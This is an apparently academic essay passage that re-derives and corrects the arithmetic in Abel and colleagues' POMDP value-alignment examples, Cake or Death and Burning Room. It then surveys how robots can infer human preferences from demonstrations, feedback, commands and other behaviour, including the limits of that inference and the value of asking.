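Abel and colleagues replace Armstrong's possible worlds with three states: "cake", in which baking is ethical; "death", in which killing is ethical; and "end", in which the problem is over. The agent cannot see whether it is in "cake" or "death", and it starts by assigning each a probability of 0.5.

The agent has the same three options as before, except that it asks a companion instead of its programmer. Baking and killing both lead to the state "end", while asking leaves the state unchanged. The agent observes the answer "cake", the answer "death", or a blank when the problem ends. The companion always tells the truth.

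| Action | Reward if the state is "cake" | Reward if the state is "death" |
|---|---|---|
| Bake one cake | 1 | 0 |
| Kill three people | 0 | 3 |
| Ask | 0 | 0 |

At even odds, the three policies worth comparing have these expected values:

- bake at once: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5;
- kill at once: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5;
- ask, then do whatever the answer says is ethical: 0.5 × (0 + 1) + 0.5 × (0 + 3) = 2.

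Asking is best at even odds and at every other uncertain belief. If q is the probability of "death", baking has value 1 − q, killing has value 3q, and asking has value 1 + 2q, which is the largest for every q strictly between 0 and 1. Asking leads the next best policy by the smaller of 3q and 1 − q. This lead peaks at 0.75 when q is 0.25, because baking and killing have equal value at that belief.

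Van Otterlo (2017), in *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*, obtained the same three values using a programming language that combines logic with probabilities and utilities, and then varied the problem. With seven potential victims instead of three, killing at once is worth 3.5 and asking is worth 4. In another variant, each of the seven has some chance of liking cake and adds to the reward if they do. The value of baking then rises to 2.455, which is still less than the value of killing.

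### What keeps the agent from killing

Asking is worth 0.5 more than killing three people without asking, entirely because it gives the agent a 0.5 chance of earning a reward of 1 for baking a cake. Strangely, the agent gains nothing from sparing people it would be wrong to kill. Killing them wrongly earns a reward of 0, the same as baking a cake when baking is wrong.

When the companion is unavailable to ask, the agent's best policy is to kill, with an expected value of 1.5 against 0.5 for baking. It would kill at any q above 0.25, so it would kill three people even if it assigned a 70% probability to baking being the ethical choice.

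Suppose the designer adds a penalty L for killing the three when killing is wrong. Killing at once is then worth

0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × L = 1.5 − 0.5L

and this falls below the 0.5 for baking only if L is greater than 2. More generally, an agent that cannot ask will kill whenever q exceeds (1 + L) ÷ (4 + L). If the designer wants it to hold off until it is 99% sure that killing is ethical, L has to be 296.

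The missing penalty doesn't change the agent's choice in the case that Abel and colleagues solve, where asking doesn't reduce its reward, because the asking policy never kills wrongly and is worth 2 whatever L is. The penalty would matter if the agent had no companion to ask.

Discounting future rewards could also change the agent's choice. Abel and colleagues include a discount factor, γ, in their definition of a POMDP but leave it out of this calculation. Asking delays the cake or the killing by one step, so with discounting, asking is worth 2γ, while killing at once is still worth 1.5. Asking is better only if γ is greater than 0.75.

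The length of a step determines how demanding that is. If γ is 0.99 per minute, the agent will wait up to 28 minutes for a reply, but if it expects to wait 29, it will kill at once. With a penalty of 2 or more, its best alternative to asking is a cake worth 0.5, so it would wait more than two hours.

Even under the asking policy, the agent expects to hear "death" half the time, and when it does, it will kill three people. Knoks and Slavkovik find this a very odd moral theory to include in the example, and cannot tell whether the "death" state represents something the agent merely cannot rule out or is part of the joke. They compare the agent to one that is unsure whether rationality requires eating nutritious food or killing itself, and sensibly asks before doing either.

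The oddity doesn't affect the algebra, but it limits the sense in which the asking policy is "sensible", as Abel and colleagues call it. The policy is sensible given two candidate utility functions and a 50–50 prior, all chosen by the designers. If they had given "death" probability 0, the agent would bake the cake without asking.

Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the agent finds only one of the morally optimal policies. This is true, because an agent that bakes at once also earns the full reward of 1 if cake is moral. But an agent that cannot see the state cannot single out that policy. Of the three policies, only asking first earns the full reward in both states, so the objection is weak.

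### Burning Room

In the second dilemma, a person tells a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the short route goes through it, and a robot taking that route has a 0.7 chance of being destroyed. The long route avoids the fire but takes longer, which gives the fire a 0.05 chance of destroying the object. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. Abel and colleagues give a can of soda as an example of an object not worth risking the robot for, and a beloved pet as an example of one that is. The dilemma extends Briggs and Scheutz's demonstration with the robot at the edge of a table.

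Each state records five yes-or-no facts:

- whether the room is on fire;
- whether the robot has been destroyed;
- whether the object has been destroyed;
- whether the person prefers the robot to the object;
- whether the person has the object safely.

These make 32 combinations, but the robot can start in only four of them, because it has not yet delivered anything and nothing has burned. It can take the short route, take the long route, or ask the person which they prefer, and the answer is always true.

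| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The object reaches the person by the short route | 10 |
| The object reaches the person by the long route | 6 |
| The fire destroys the object | −10 |
| The fire destroys the robot, and the person prefers the object | −5 |
| The fire destroys the robot, and the person prefers the robot | −20 |
| The robot asks | −0.5 |

The short route earns more because the person would rather have the object sooner. Abel and colleagues write these rewards as separate cases of one function, but their policy values make sense only if one adds up all the cases that apply.

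The table does not quite match the story. In the story, the robot is unsure how much the object matters. In the table, the object has the same value whatever the person prefers, and only the penalty for losing the robot changes. So when the robot hears that the person prefers the object, it learns that its own loss would matter little, rather than that the object is a pet.

Abel and colleagues compare three policies. The robot can always take the long route, or always take the short one. Under the third policy, it asks if there is a fire, then takes the short route if the person prefers the object and the long route if the person prefers the robot. If there is no fire, it takes the short route without asking. They print these values:

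| Policy | Fire, person prefers the robot | Fire, person prefers the object | No fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6 |
| Always short | −11 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Ask if there is a fire | −0.5 + 5.7γ | −0.5 + 6.5γ | 10 |

"Learning People's Preferences While Acting on Them" concludes that the robot should take the short route if there is no fire and ask first if there is one. Taking the short route is right when there is no fire, because 10 is more than 6 and nothing threatens the robot. Whether the robot should ask first when there is a fire depends on how likely it thinks each preference is, and the paper gives no starting belief for this dilemma.

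Let p be the robot's belief that the person prefers the object, and leave out discounting. In a fire, the printed values give:

- long route: 5.7;
- short route: 6.5p − 11(1 − p) = 17.5p − 11;
- ask first: −0.5 + 5.7(1 − p) + 6.5p = 5.2 + 0.8p.

Asking is better than taking the long route only if p is greater than 0.625, and better than taking the short route only if p is less than about 0.97. At even odds, asking has an expected reward of 5.6 and the long route 5.7, so the robot should take the long route without asking. A robot that would otherwise take the long route gains from asking only if it learns that the short route is acceptable, which raises its reward by 0.8. At even odds that gain averages 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it loses by asking.

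Discounting makes asking less attractive still. If γ is below about 0.96, asking is not the best choice at any belief.

### Recalculating the values

The printed values also contain errors. The long route's value of 5.7 is the 0.95 chance that the object survives times the reward of 6 for delivering it. This omits the penalty of 10 for the 0.05 chance that the fire destroys the object. With the penalty, the long route's value is 5.7 − 0.5 = 5.2.

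The two values for the short route are inconsistent. When the person prefers the robot, the paper counts the object as delivered only if the robot survives, which gives 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11. When the person prefers the object, the paper counts it as delivered every time, which gives 10 − 0.7 × 5 = 6.5. If the robot always delivers the object, the first value should be 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −4. If it delivers the object only when it survives, the second should be 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5.

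The first row below uses the values that Abel and colleagues report. The other two rows and the entire last column are calculated from their rewards and probabilities.

| Assumption | Long route | Short route, person prefers the robot | Short route, person prefers the object | Beliefs p at which asking is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 5.7 | −11 | 6.5 | 0.625 to 0.97 |
| The robot always delivers the object | 5.2 | −4 | 6.5 | 0.38 to 0.95 |
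| The robot delivers the object only if it survives | 5.2 | −11 | −0.5 | None |

If the robot always delivers the object, then at even odds asking is worth −0.5 + 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 5.35, and the long route is worth 5.2. Asking is then better by 0.15, so the conclusion that the robot should ask is correct.

If the robot delivers the object only when it survives, it should never ask. The long route is better than the short one even for a person who prefers the object, so no answer could change what the robot does. If the fire also destroys the object whenever it destroys the robot, the short route is even worse, at −18 or −7.5 depending on what the person prefers.

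Abel and colleagues probably meant the robot to deliver the object either way. The story is about whether to sacrifice a robot for something the person values more, and there is little point in sacrificing it if the object usually stays in the fire. Their state description also allows this, because it records the robot's loss and the object's delivery separately. But they say the fire may destroy the robot while it is fetching the object, which makes a successful delivery hard to picture. "Damage", the word van Otterlo uses, would fit better than "destroy".

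Van Otterlo's solution of Burning Room supports this reading. With a 0.5 chance of fire and even odds on the person's preference, it gives 5.6 for always taking the long route, 5.625 for always taking the short route and 7.675 for asking if there is a fire. These values follow exactly from 5.2, −4 and 6.5. For example, the asking policy earns 10 without a fire and 5.35 with one, which average to 7.675. In a footnote, van Otterlo attributes the slight difference from the 2016 numbers to a different interpretation of what happens when the robot is damaged. This explains the difference for the short route, but the long route differs because the 2016 value omits the penalty for losing the object.

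### The policy that was left out

Asking scores higher in van Otterlo's solution, 7.675 to 5.625, but the comparison is unfair because only the asking policy lets the robot respond to the fire. The other two policies make it take the same route whether or not the room is burning. A robot could also take the long route if there is a fire and the short route if there isn't, without asking. Abel and colleagues mention in a footnote that two policies of this kind exist, but leave out the calculations because they consider the behaviour trivially uninteresting.

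With the recalculated values, this omitted policy is worth 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.6. Asking is worth 2.05 more than the short route, of which 1.975 comes from noticing the fire and 0.075 from learning what the person wants. With the printed values, the omitted policy is the best, since it is worth 7.85 and asking is worth 7.8.

Another problem for any policy that depends on the fire is that the printed set of observations includes no sign of fire. It contains only the answers "robot" and "object" and a blank, so a robot that starts out unsure whether the room is burning cannot follow the asking policy as described.

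The designer could easily repair this by letting the robot observe whether there is a fire before its first choice, or by splitting Burning Room into two problems, one in which the robot starts out certain that there is a fire and one in which it starts out certain that there is not. The values in the tables are correct for either repair.

Alternatively, one can take the printed model literally and suppose that the robot really cannot tell. Assume again a 0.5 chance of fire, even odds on the person's preference, and a robot that always delivers the object. If it hears "robot", the long route is worth 5.6 and the short route 3, so it takes the long one. If it hears "object", the short route is worth 8.25 and the long route 5.6, so it takes the short one. Asking is therefore worth

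0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × 8.25 − 0.5 = 6.425

against 5.625 for the better of the two routes without asking.

So asking gains the robot 0.8 if it cannot see the fire, but only 0.075 if it can. The person's preference matters less to a robot that can see, because it takes the short route whenever there is no fire, whatever the person prefers. A robot that cannot see must choose a route without knowing the danger, so the preference affects every trip. Even the printed values favour asking when the robot cannot see the fire, by 6.55 to 5.85. The advice to ask at even odds therefore holds for that robot, but Abel and colleagues give it for one that can see.

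### Small examples and larger tests

Cake or Death is a single example, but that is enough to show that an agent with the utility function in its hidden state can choose to ask a question when asking carries no penalty. With the same options and stakes, both of Armstrong's faulty agents chose three deaths over asking. Burning Room, once corrected, shows that such an agent can also weigh the benefit of asking against a penalty, and skip the question when the answer is unlikely to help. Both examples are small enough for anyone to check every step, and the errors in Burning Room would have been harder to find in a simulation that reported only average rewards.

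Neither example is evidence that agents of this kind usually ask when people would want them to. Abel and colleagues chose the rewards and probabilities by hand, and in Burning Room the decision to ask at even odds depends on whether a damaged robot still delivers the object. The examples also don't test learning in any demanding sense. The agent knows all the probabilities beforehand, a single truthful answer removes all its doubt about what is ethical, and its next choice ends the problem.

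Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did not use either dilemma because both have so few states. They built larger tasks instead. In one, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk, with sixteen babies in its way, five of whom are crying. The robot earns 20 for reaching the milk and loses 1 for every other step, and the reward function contains nothing about babies. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot can do well at its task in many ways while hurting or ignoring babies.

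Wu and Lin gave the robot extra rewards and penalties where its behaviour differed sharply from a set of simulated human examples. These examples were random walks that followed two rules 95% of the time, to go round quiet babies and to comfort crying babies nearby. The robot learned to do both, and it comforted more babies than the simulated people did because it could plan a route past several of them.

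This tests learning better than either dilemma does, since the robot has to discover good behaviour by trial and error. But it does not test the 2016 model. Wu and Lin assume that most human behaviour is ethical and use that behaviour to adjust the rewards, so their robot has no belief about which ethical utility function is correct. It also has no action like asking, whose only benefit is the information it brings.

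## What counts as evidence of a person's preferences

In both dilemmas the robot can take an action called "ask" and receive a true one-word answer. Abel and colleagues meant this as an abstraction of the real problem of how people communicate what they value. A person may show the robot what to do, scold it, give it an order or say nothing. In the POMDP all of these are observations, and the observation function O must give the probability of each one under every candidate utility function.

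Abel and colleagues did not write such a function for any real person. They pointed to research on learning from demonstrations, approval and disapproval, and natural language, which could supply parts of it.

### When the answer may be wrong

Suppose the companion in Cake or Death is fallible. Let q now be the probability that the companion's answer is right, whichever option is moral, and suppose the agent initially considers both options equally likely to be moral.

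If the agent hears "death", its belief in "death" becomes q, and killing is worth 3q. If it hears "cake", baking is worth q and killing is still worth 3(1 − q). Baking is the better choice only if q > 3(1 − q), which means q > 0.75. Each answer comes up half the time, so an agent that does as it is told expects

0.5 × 3q + 0.5 × q = 2q

against 1.5 for killing at once. With a companion who is right 90% of the time, asking is worth 1.8. With one who is right 70% of the time, the agent would kill even after hearing "cake", because 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 is more than 0.7. No answer can change what it does, so asking is worth nothing to it. (A companion who is wrong more than three times in four is useful again, provided the agent knows this and does the opposite.)

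The threshold of 0.75 comes from the stakes. If killing wrongly carries a penalty of 2, any q above 0.5 makes the answer useful.

Several weak answers together can also change what the agent does, even when one alone would not. With q = 0.7, two answers of "cake" raise the belief in "cake" to 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, and the agent bakes. Asking twice is worth 1.61, although asking once is worth no more than not asking. This assumes that the two errors are independent, but a companion who has misunderstood the question will probably give the same wrong answer both times.

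### A noisily rational person

An answer is right or wrong, but most of what people do is neither. To learn from Ruth's behaviour, the robot needs a rule for how her wishes affect it. The usual rule is that she tends to choose what is better for her, and makes small mistakes more often than large ones:

P(c | u) = exp(b × u(c)) ÷ Σ exp(b × u(c′))

Here c is the option she chose, u(c) is its value to her, and the sum runs over every option c′ she had. The number b measures how reliably she picks the best option. At b = 0 she chooses at random, and as b grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. Researchers call such a person noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational.

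Say the robot sees Ruth file a pile of papers herself. With the same rewards as before (+1 or −1 for filing, 0 for leaving) and b = 1, the probability that she files the pile is

- e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73 if she wants the papers filed;
- e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.27 if she wants them left.

Each pile she files multiplies the robot's odds that she wants the piles filed by e, about 2.7, and each pile she leaves divides those odds by e. Starting from even odds, one filed pile raises the robot's belief that she wants them filed to 0.73.

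Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form by supposing we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best by an average of ε. The exponential rule has the most entropy of all choice rules with that shortfall, so it adds no further assumptions. Each ε corresponds to one b. When Ruth wants her papers filed and b is 1, she achieves an average of 0.73 out of a possible 1, so ε is 0.27. When b is 2, ε is 0.12.

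The formula contains b and u only as a product. Ruth would behave exactly the same if filing were worth 2 to her and b were 0.5. Her choices therefore show how strongly she feels only if the designer has fixed b. The robot needs this information to weigh her wishes against the bother of a question.

### Demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the demonstrator's behaviour was optimal and described the set of reward functions that would make it optimal. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced that set with a probability distribution over reward functions, which is the form a POMDP needs.

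Their robot watches an expert take action a₁ in state s₁, a₂ in s₂, and so on. It gives each state-action pair a likelihood proportional to exp(b × Q*(s, a)), then multiplies these likelihoods together and by a prior over reward functions. The likelihood uses Q*, which is Q^π for the best policy π, instead of the immediate reward because many useful steps have no reward of their own. For example, Ruth opens the cabinet only so that she can put papers in it.

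The method assumes that the expert is trying to collect reward, rather than experimenting, and that the expert's policy does not change over time. Ramachandran and Amir tested it on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two simulated experts. One had stopped learning just short of the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method estimated rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Both experts were close to the assumed model, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work for people whose behavior departs further from it.

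Ramachandran and Amir also proved that a robot that has finished learning should plan for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. This is how the agent in Cake or Death reasons when it has nobody to ask. An agent that can still learn also has to consider the value of finding out which reward function is correct, which the average leaves out.

### Approval, disapproval and silence

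People also react to what a robot does. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) treats these reactions as messages whose meaning depends on the trainer's habits. Its algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), differs from the obvious approach, which counts praise as +1, scolding as −1 and silence as 0, and has the robot maximise the total.

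In SABL the trainer judges whether the action was correct, and misjudges it with probability ε (here an error rate, unrelated to the shortfall above). A trainer who thinks the action was correct gives praise with probability 1 − μ⁺ and otherwise stays silent. A trainer who thinks it was wrong scolds with probability 1 − μ⁻ and otherwise stays silent. So

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

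Suppose Ruth misjudges one action in ten, and the robot has just filed a pile, which was as likely to be wrong as right. Her silence can then mean three things.

| Ruth's habit | Silence if correct | Silence if wrong | Belief that filing was correct, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually praises, rarely scolds (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9) | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Usually scolds, rarely praises (μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
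| Usually does both (μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Praise itself is easier to interpret because it is nine times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, whatever the person's habits are.

Loftin and colleagues found that trainers do differ in this way. Of 227 participants, 125 mostly praised correct actions and ignored wrong ones, 93 usually responded to both, 6 mostly punished and 3 rarely responded at all. In an online study, 126 users taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. The dog had to learn which of four directions to run in for each of twelve places where a rat might appear. SABL learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numbers.

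This is good evidence that feedback is better understood as a message than as a reward. But SABL learns which action is correct in each situation, not why it is correct, so on its own it does not produce a belief about utility functions.

### Commands

In *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues (2014) used SABL's formulas to treat praise and scolding as evidence about reward functions. Each possible task in their simulated house is a reward function, such as 1 for getting the yellow chair into the red room and 0 otherwise. An action counts as correct for a task if it is optimal under that task's reward function.

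A command is evidence about the task too. For each possible task, the robot calculates how likely the trainer would be to use those words, using a statistical translation model that pairs English words with terms like "blockInRoom". It starts on the most probable task, updates its belief after each of the trainer's reactions, and switches if another task becomes more probable. When the session ends, it uses its final belief to retrain the translation model.

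In a very small test of this system, one of its designers gave it seven training commands, and it interpreted four correctly before receiving any feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues attributed one of the four to luck, and in the other three there was only one object to move. *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015) describes a related system that learned from commands paired with demonstrations. It handled commands in new surroundings, and its designers could transfer what it had learned to a robot with different actions. A list of movements would not have transferred, since the second robot could not have carried them out.

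Commands leave much unstated, but what a person chose not to say can help show what they want. Suppose Ruth tells the robot, "Don't move the letters." The robot could obey her by doing nothing. But if she had wanted that, she could have said, "Don't move anything," so her narrower command suggests that she wants the robot to do something.

Jeon and colleagues capture this by valuing an instruction at the average value of all the behaviour that fits it. Suppose the robot can leave everything or file everything except the letters, and Ruth values the one she wants at 1 and the other at 0. "Don't move the letters" fits both, so it is worth 0.5 to her either way. "Don't move anything" is worth 1 if she wants everything left and 0 if she wants the rest filed. With b = 4, she chooses the sentence about letters with probability 0.88 if she wants the rest filed and 0.12 if she wants everything left.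 When she says it, the robot's belief that it should file the rest rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If the robot had only checked which behaviour her words allowed, its belief would have stayed at 0.50.

### One formula for every channel

Jeon and colleagues propose that the same formula we applied to an act and a sentence also applies to nearly everything else a person does around a robot. They call behaviour that fits the formula a reward-rational choice. To apply it, the designer has to specify the options the person was choosing from and the robot behaviour each option stands for. The table applies their scheme to Ruth.

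| What Ruth does | What she could have done | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two tidying plans | Pick the other | The two plans |
| Files a pile herself | Deal with it in any other way | The same handling, done by the robot |
| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Push it any other way | The arm's planned path, bent to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Let it carry on | Stopping where it is, or finishing the job |
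| Scolds it | Praise it | What she expected it to do, or what it did |
| Has left her papers in date order | Leave them in any other state | The past actions that could have led to each state |

If Ruth switches the robot off as it reaches for a pile, she chooses an outcome worth 0 over one worth +1 if she wants the papers filed or −1 if she wants them left. With b = 1, this raises the robot's belief that she wants them left from 0.50 to 0.73. When she filed a pile herself, the robot's belief shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction.

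The last row matters for the evening when Ruth was out. Papers do not fall into date order by themselves, so their order on the table is evidence of what she wants, even before she has said or done anything in the robot's presence.

If the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward function, the robot can multiply their likelihoods, with a separate b for each channel. But if Ruth tidies the hall and asks for a tidy kitchen because her mother is visiting, a robot that treats the two as independent will overestimate how much she cares about tidiness. Jeon and colleagues add that the choice of channel is informative. If Ruth reaches for the off switch when she could have nudged the arm, probably no nudge would have been enough.

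They also compared channels in eight simulated grid worlds, four for training and four for testing, and averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations taught the robot most at the start, and comparisons between two paths became more useful later, for fine adjustments.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Even perfect observation of a person's behaviour can leave it unclear what they value. In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, an expert keeps returning to a state that leads at random either back to itself or to one of two other states. The expert would behave the same way whichever of the three they valued.

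In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) distinguish this ambiguity from two others. Watching an optimal expert in enough different environments would resolve the first, which includes cases like the one above. The second arises because multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. They consider this one harmless because the person's order of preference stays the same.

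Rescaling a utility function can change what the POMDP agent does. If the reward for killing in the "death" state were 0.5 instead of 3, a person who always acted optimally on that utility function would behave exactly as before. But at even odds, killing at once would be worth 0.25 and baking 0.5, so an agent with nobody to ask would bake the cake. The agent averages over candidate utility functions, so it needs a common scale for them, which optimal behaviour does not provide.

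The ambiguity that most concerns Armstrong and Mindermann arises when the person is not fully rational. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The robot sees only the policy π = p(R). Suppose Ruth always leaves her papers on the table. At least four explanations predict this perfectly:

- she wants the papers left, and acts accordingly;
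- she wants them filed, and always does the opposite of what she wants;
- she wants nothing, and follows a fixed routine;
- she values each thing she does simply because it is what she does.

More observation cannot help us choose among the four explanations, because they all make the same predictions about everything she will ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot count on the sensible explanation being the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (p, R).

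Any pair that explains Ruth must contain enough information to reproduce her policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The "fixed routine" explanation and the one in which every act is its own reward each add only a few characters to that shortest program, so both are close to the minimum length. A sensible account must also record where Ruth falls short of her own goals and by how much, and people disagree about these judgements even when they agree about what she did. Adding two minus signs to the first Ruth gives the Ruth who always does the opposite of what she wants, so the two programs are almost the same length.

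Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the routine and the minus signs, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that every sensible account is longer, and support this with evidence from psychology. Even if the conjecture is false, the result about the minus signs is enough to show that simplicity is not a reliable guide to Ruth's preferences, since a robot that confuses them with their opposite could hardly do worse.

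In the terms of the 2016 model, O contains an assumption about the planner that the robot cannot learn from watching people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They hope to find a minimal set that would let a robot infer the rest from enough data. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

A small calculation supports the hope but also shows its limit. If the robot considers it equally likely that Ruth has b = 1 or the perverse b = −1, seeing her file a pile doesn't change its belief about what she wants. If it is 95% sure that she is not perverse, seeing her file one pile raises its belief that she wants the papers filed to 0.71, nearly the 0.73 it would reach if it were certain she was not perverse, so a weak assumption recovers most of the evidence. However many piles she files, though,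 the belief will never pass 0.95, because a perverse Ruth who wanted the papers left would file them just as often as a non-perverse Ruth who wanted them filed.

Evidence other than behaviour might reveal more about a person's preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet at poker, either because she wants to win money or because she wants Bob to win and has judged from his confidence that he will. Her reasoning uses the cards in the first case and Bob's manner in the second. Someone who could inspect that reasoning could tell the two cases apart, if they knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob.

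### When the model of the person is wrong

Even a weak, plausible assumption about people can be false. Noisy rationality, for example, treats people's mistakes as random, so that they cancel out over time, but many human mistakes are systematic.

Suppose Ruth wants her papers filed but puts it off four evenings in five. Over ten evenings, she leaves the pile eight times and files it twice. A robot that assumes b = 1 multiplies the odds that she wants the pile left by e each time she leaves it, and divides them by e each time she files it. The odds end at e⁶, about 400 to 1, so the robot assigns a 99.8% probability to a false conclusion. A robot that correctly modelled how often Ruth would put off filing if she wanted it done would assign that conclusion a probability of 0.47, close to the initial 0.5, and would have good reason to ask her.

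Other errors are less severe. If b is really 1 and the robot assumes 3, then after seeing one filed pile it will assign "file" a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.73. Its estimate moves in the right direction, but it may stop asking too soon. If the cabinet was locked, Ruth had only one option, so the pile on the table is not evidence of her wishes. A robot that does not know about the lock will still raise its probability for "leave" to 0.73. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk wherever the robot has to guess what the options were.

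The robot can also be wrong about how much Ruth discounts the future. Say she takes a benefit worth 1 today over a different one in ten days. If the robot assumes that she makes the best choice and has a discount factor of 0.99 per day, it concludes that the later benefit is worth less than 1.11 to her. If her discount factor is actually 0.9, the later benefit could be worth up to 2.87. Skalse and Abate study errors of this general kind in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

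Loftin and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong model of feedback with real trainers. SABL assumed that people usually respond to both correct and wrong actions, so silence had almost no effect on what it learned. Their second study had 43 users, all from dog-training forums, who were more likely to praise good actions and ignore bad ones. SABL learned the task perfectly in only 23% of these sessions, compared with 50% for a version that inferred each trainer's habits during training.

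That version still assumed that a trainer's reaction depends only on whether the latest action was correct. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people also respond to the learner's recent behavior. Ruth might praise the robot for sparing her letters in its first week and say nothing about it in its tenth. If the robot has learned that she usually praises correct actions, it will take her silence as a complaint. A designer can let O depend on the robot's recent behavior, but this makes the model larger. O also has to change if Ruth acts to teach the robot, or if the robot has influenced her answer.

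A wrong O also removes the guarantee that a free question never hurts, because that guarantee applies to expected value under the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the agent in Cake or Death believes that its companion is always right, but the companion is right only 60% of the time. The agent expects 2 from asking, but following the answer is actually worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, less than the 1.5 it would have got without asking.

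Jeon and colleagues accept that a robot with a bad enough model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. The designer can make the companion's reliability part of the hidden state, as Loftin and colleagues did with their trainers' habits. But their algorithm could learn what a trainer's silence meant because praise and scolding had already shown which action was correct in some situations. To learn how reliable its companion is, an agent likewise needs some questions whose answers it already has.

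## When to ask and when to act

Even a companion who always tells the truth may be busy, so the agent has to judge when a question is worth the trouble. Many learning algorithms handle this with a special rule, such as trying a random action now and then, or adding a bonus for discovering something new. The agent that Abel and colleagues describe needs no such rule. If its belief is b, the value of action a is

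Q*(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_ω Pr(ω | b, a) V*(b_ω)

The first sum is the action's expected reward. The second is the reward the agent expects afterwards, once it has seen observation ω and updated its belief to b_ω. Information raises the total only if some observation would lead the agent to choose differently later. Ruth's robot would therefore never ask her favourite colour, however little it knew about her taste, unless the answer could affect what it did with the papers.

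The value of information is the reward the agent expects if it decides with the answer to a question, minus the reward it expects if it decides without it. The agent asks when this difference is greater than what it loses by asking, although a planner that only approximates V* can misjudge the difference.

### What a question is worth

In Cake or Death, let p be the probability the agent assigns to the state being "death", and let c be the reward it loses by asking. Baking without asking is still worth 1 − p and killing without asking is still worth 3p, but asking is now worth 1 + 2p − c.

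Asking is better than baking if p > c/3 and better than killing if p < 1 − c, so it is the best choice when p is between c/3 and 1 − c. With c = 0.1, the range is 0.033 to 0.9. It narrows as c rises and vanishes at c = 0.75, where both ends equal 0.25.

Below the lower end, the agent bakes without asking. An answer would change its choice only if the truth were "death", in which case it would earn 3 instead of 0, so asking is worth 3p. Above the upper end, the agent kills without asking. An answer would change that choice only if cake were right, in which case the agent would gain the reward of 1 for a cake, so asking is worth 1 − p.

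The agent must be more certain to choose cake without asking than to kill without asking. If c is 0.1, it asks when it is 91% sure that cake is right, but kills three people without asking when it is 91% sure that killing is right. This is again because the model has no penalty for killing wrongly. With a penalty L, the upper end of the range in which the agent asks moves to 1 − c/(1 + L). A penalty of 296, which makes an agent without a companion wait for 99% certainty before killing, would make this one keep asking until it was 99.97% sure.

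The agent also has less reason to ask when its companion is unreliable. At even odds, it will give up as much as 0.5 in reward for an answer that is certain to be right, but only 0.3 for one from a companion who is right nine times in ten.

In a home, c would mostly be the owner's attention. *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2021) points out that if a robot cooking dinner asks permission every 30 seconds, its owner might as well cook. The paper suggests that a robot ask only before potentially harmful actions, which it calls "critical". A model trained on people's ratings would score each action's criticality from 0 to 1, and the robot would need permission for any action that scored above a threshold.

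This rule depends on the action, not on the agent's doubts, so it would stop the agent that is 91% sure before it killed anyone. But it also produces false alarms. Spielberg and Azaria accept that a simple model might flag "Add some detergent to the laundry!" because detergent is dangerous in a salad. The model could also miss "Put the baby on the balcony!", which contains no dangerous word, so they would let the owner list people and objects that always require permission. To set the threshold, they would have people label which actions need permission, then choose the highest threshold that still catches, for example, 95% of those. The robot would carry out the other 5% without asking. They did not build or test such a model.

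### Would the agent experiment on people?

Abel and colleagues conclude from Burning Room that, because the agent doesn't gather information when the penalty for doing so is too high, it would not "perform horrible medical experiments on people" to find out whether such experiments are highly unethical.

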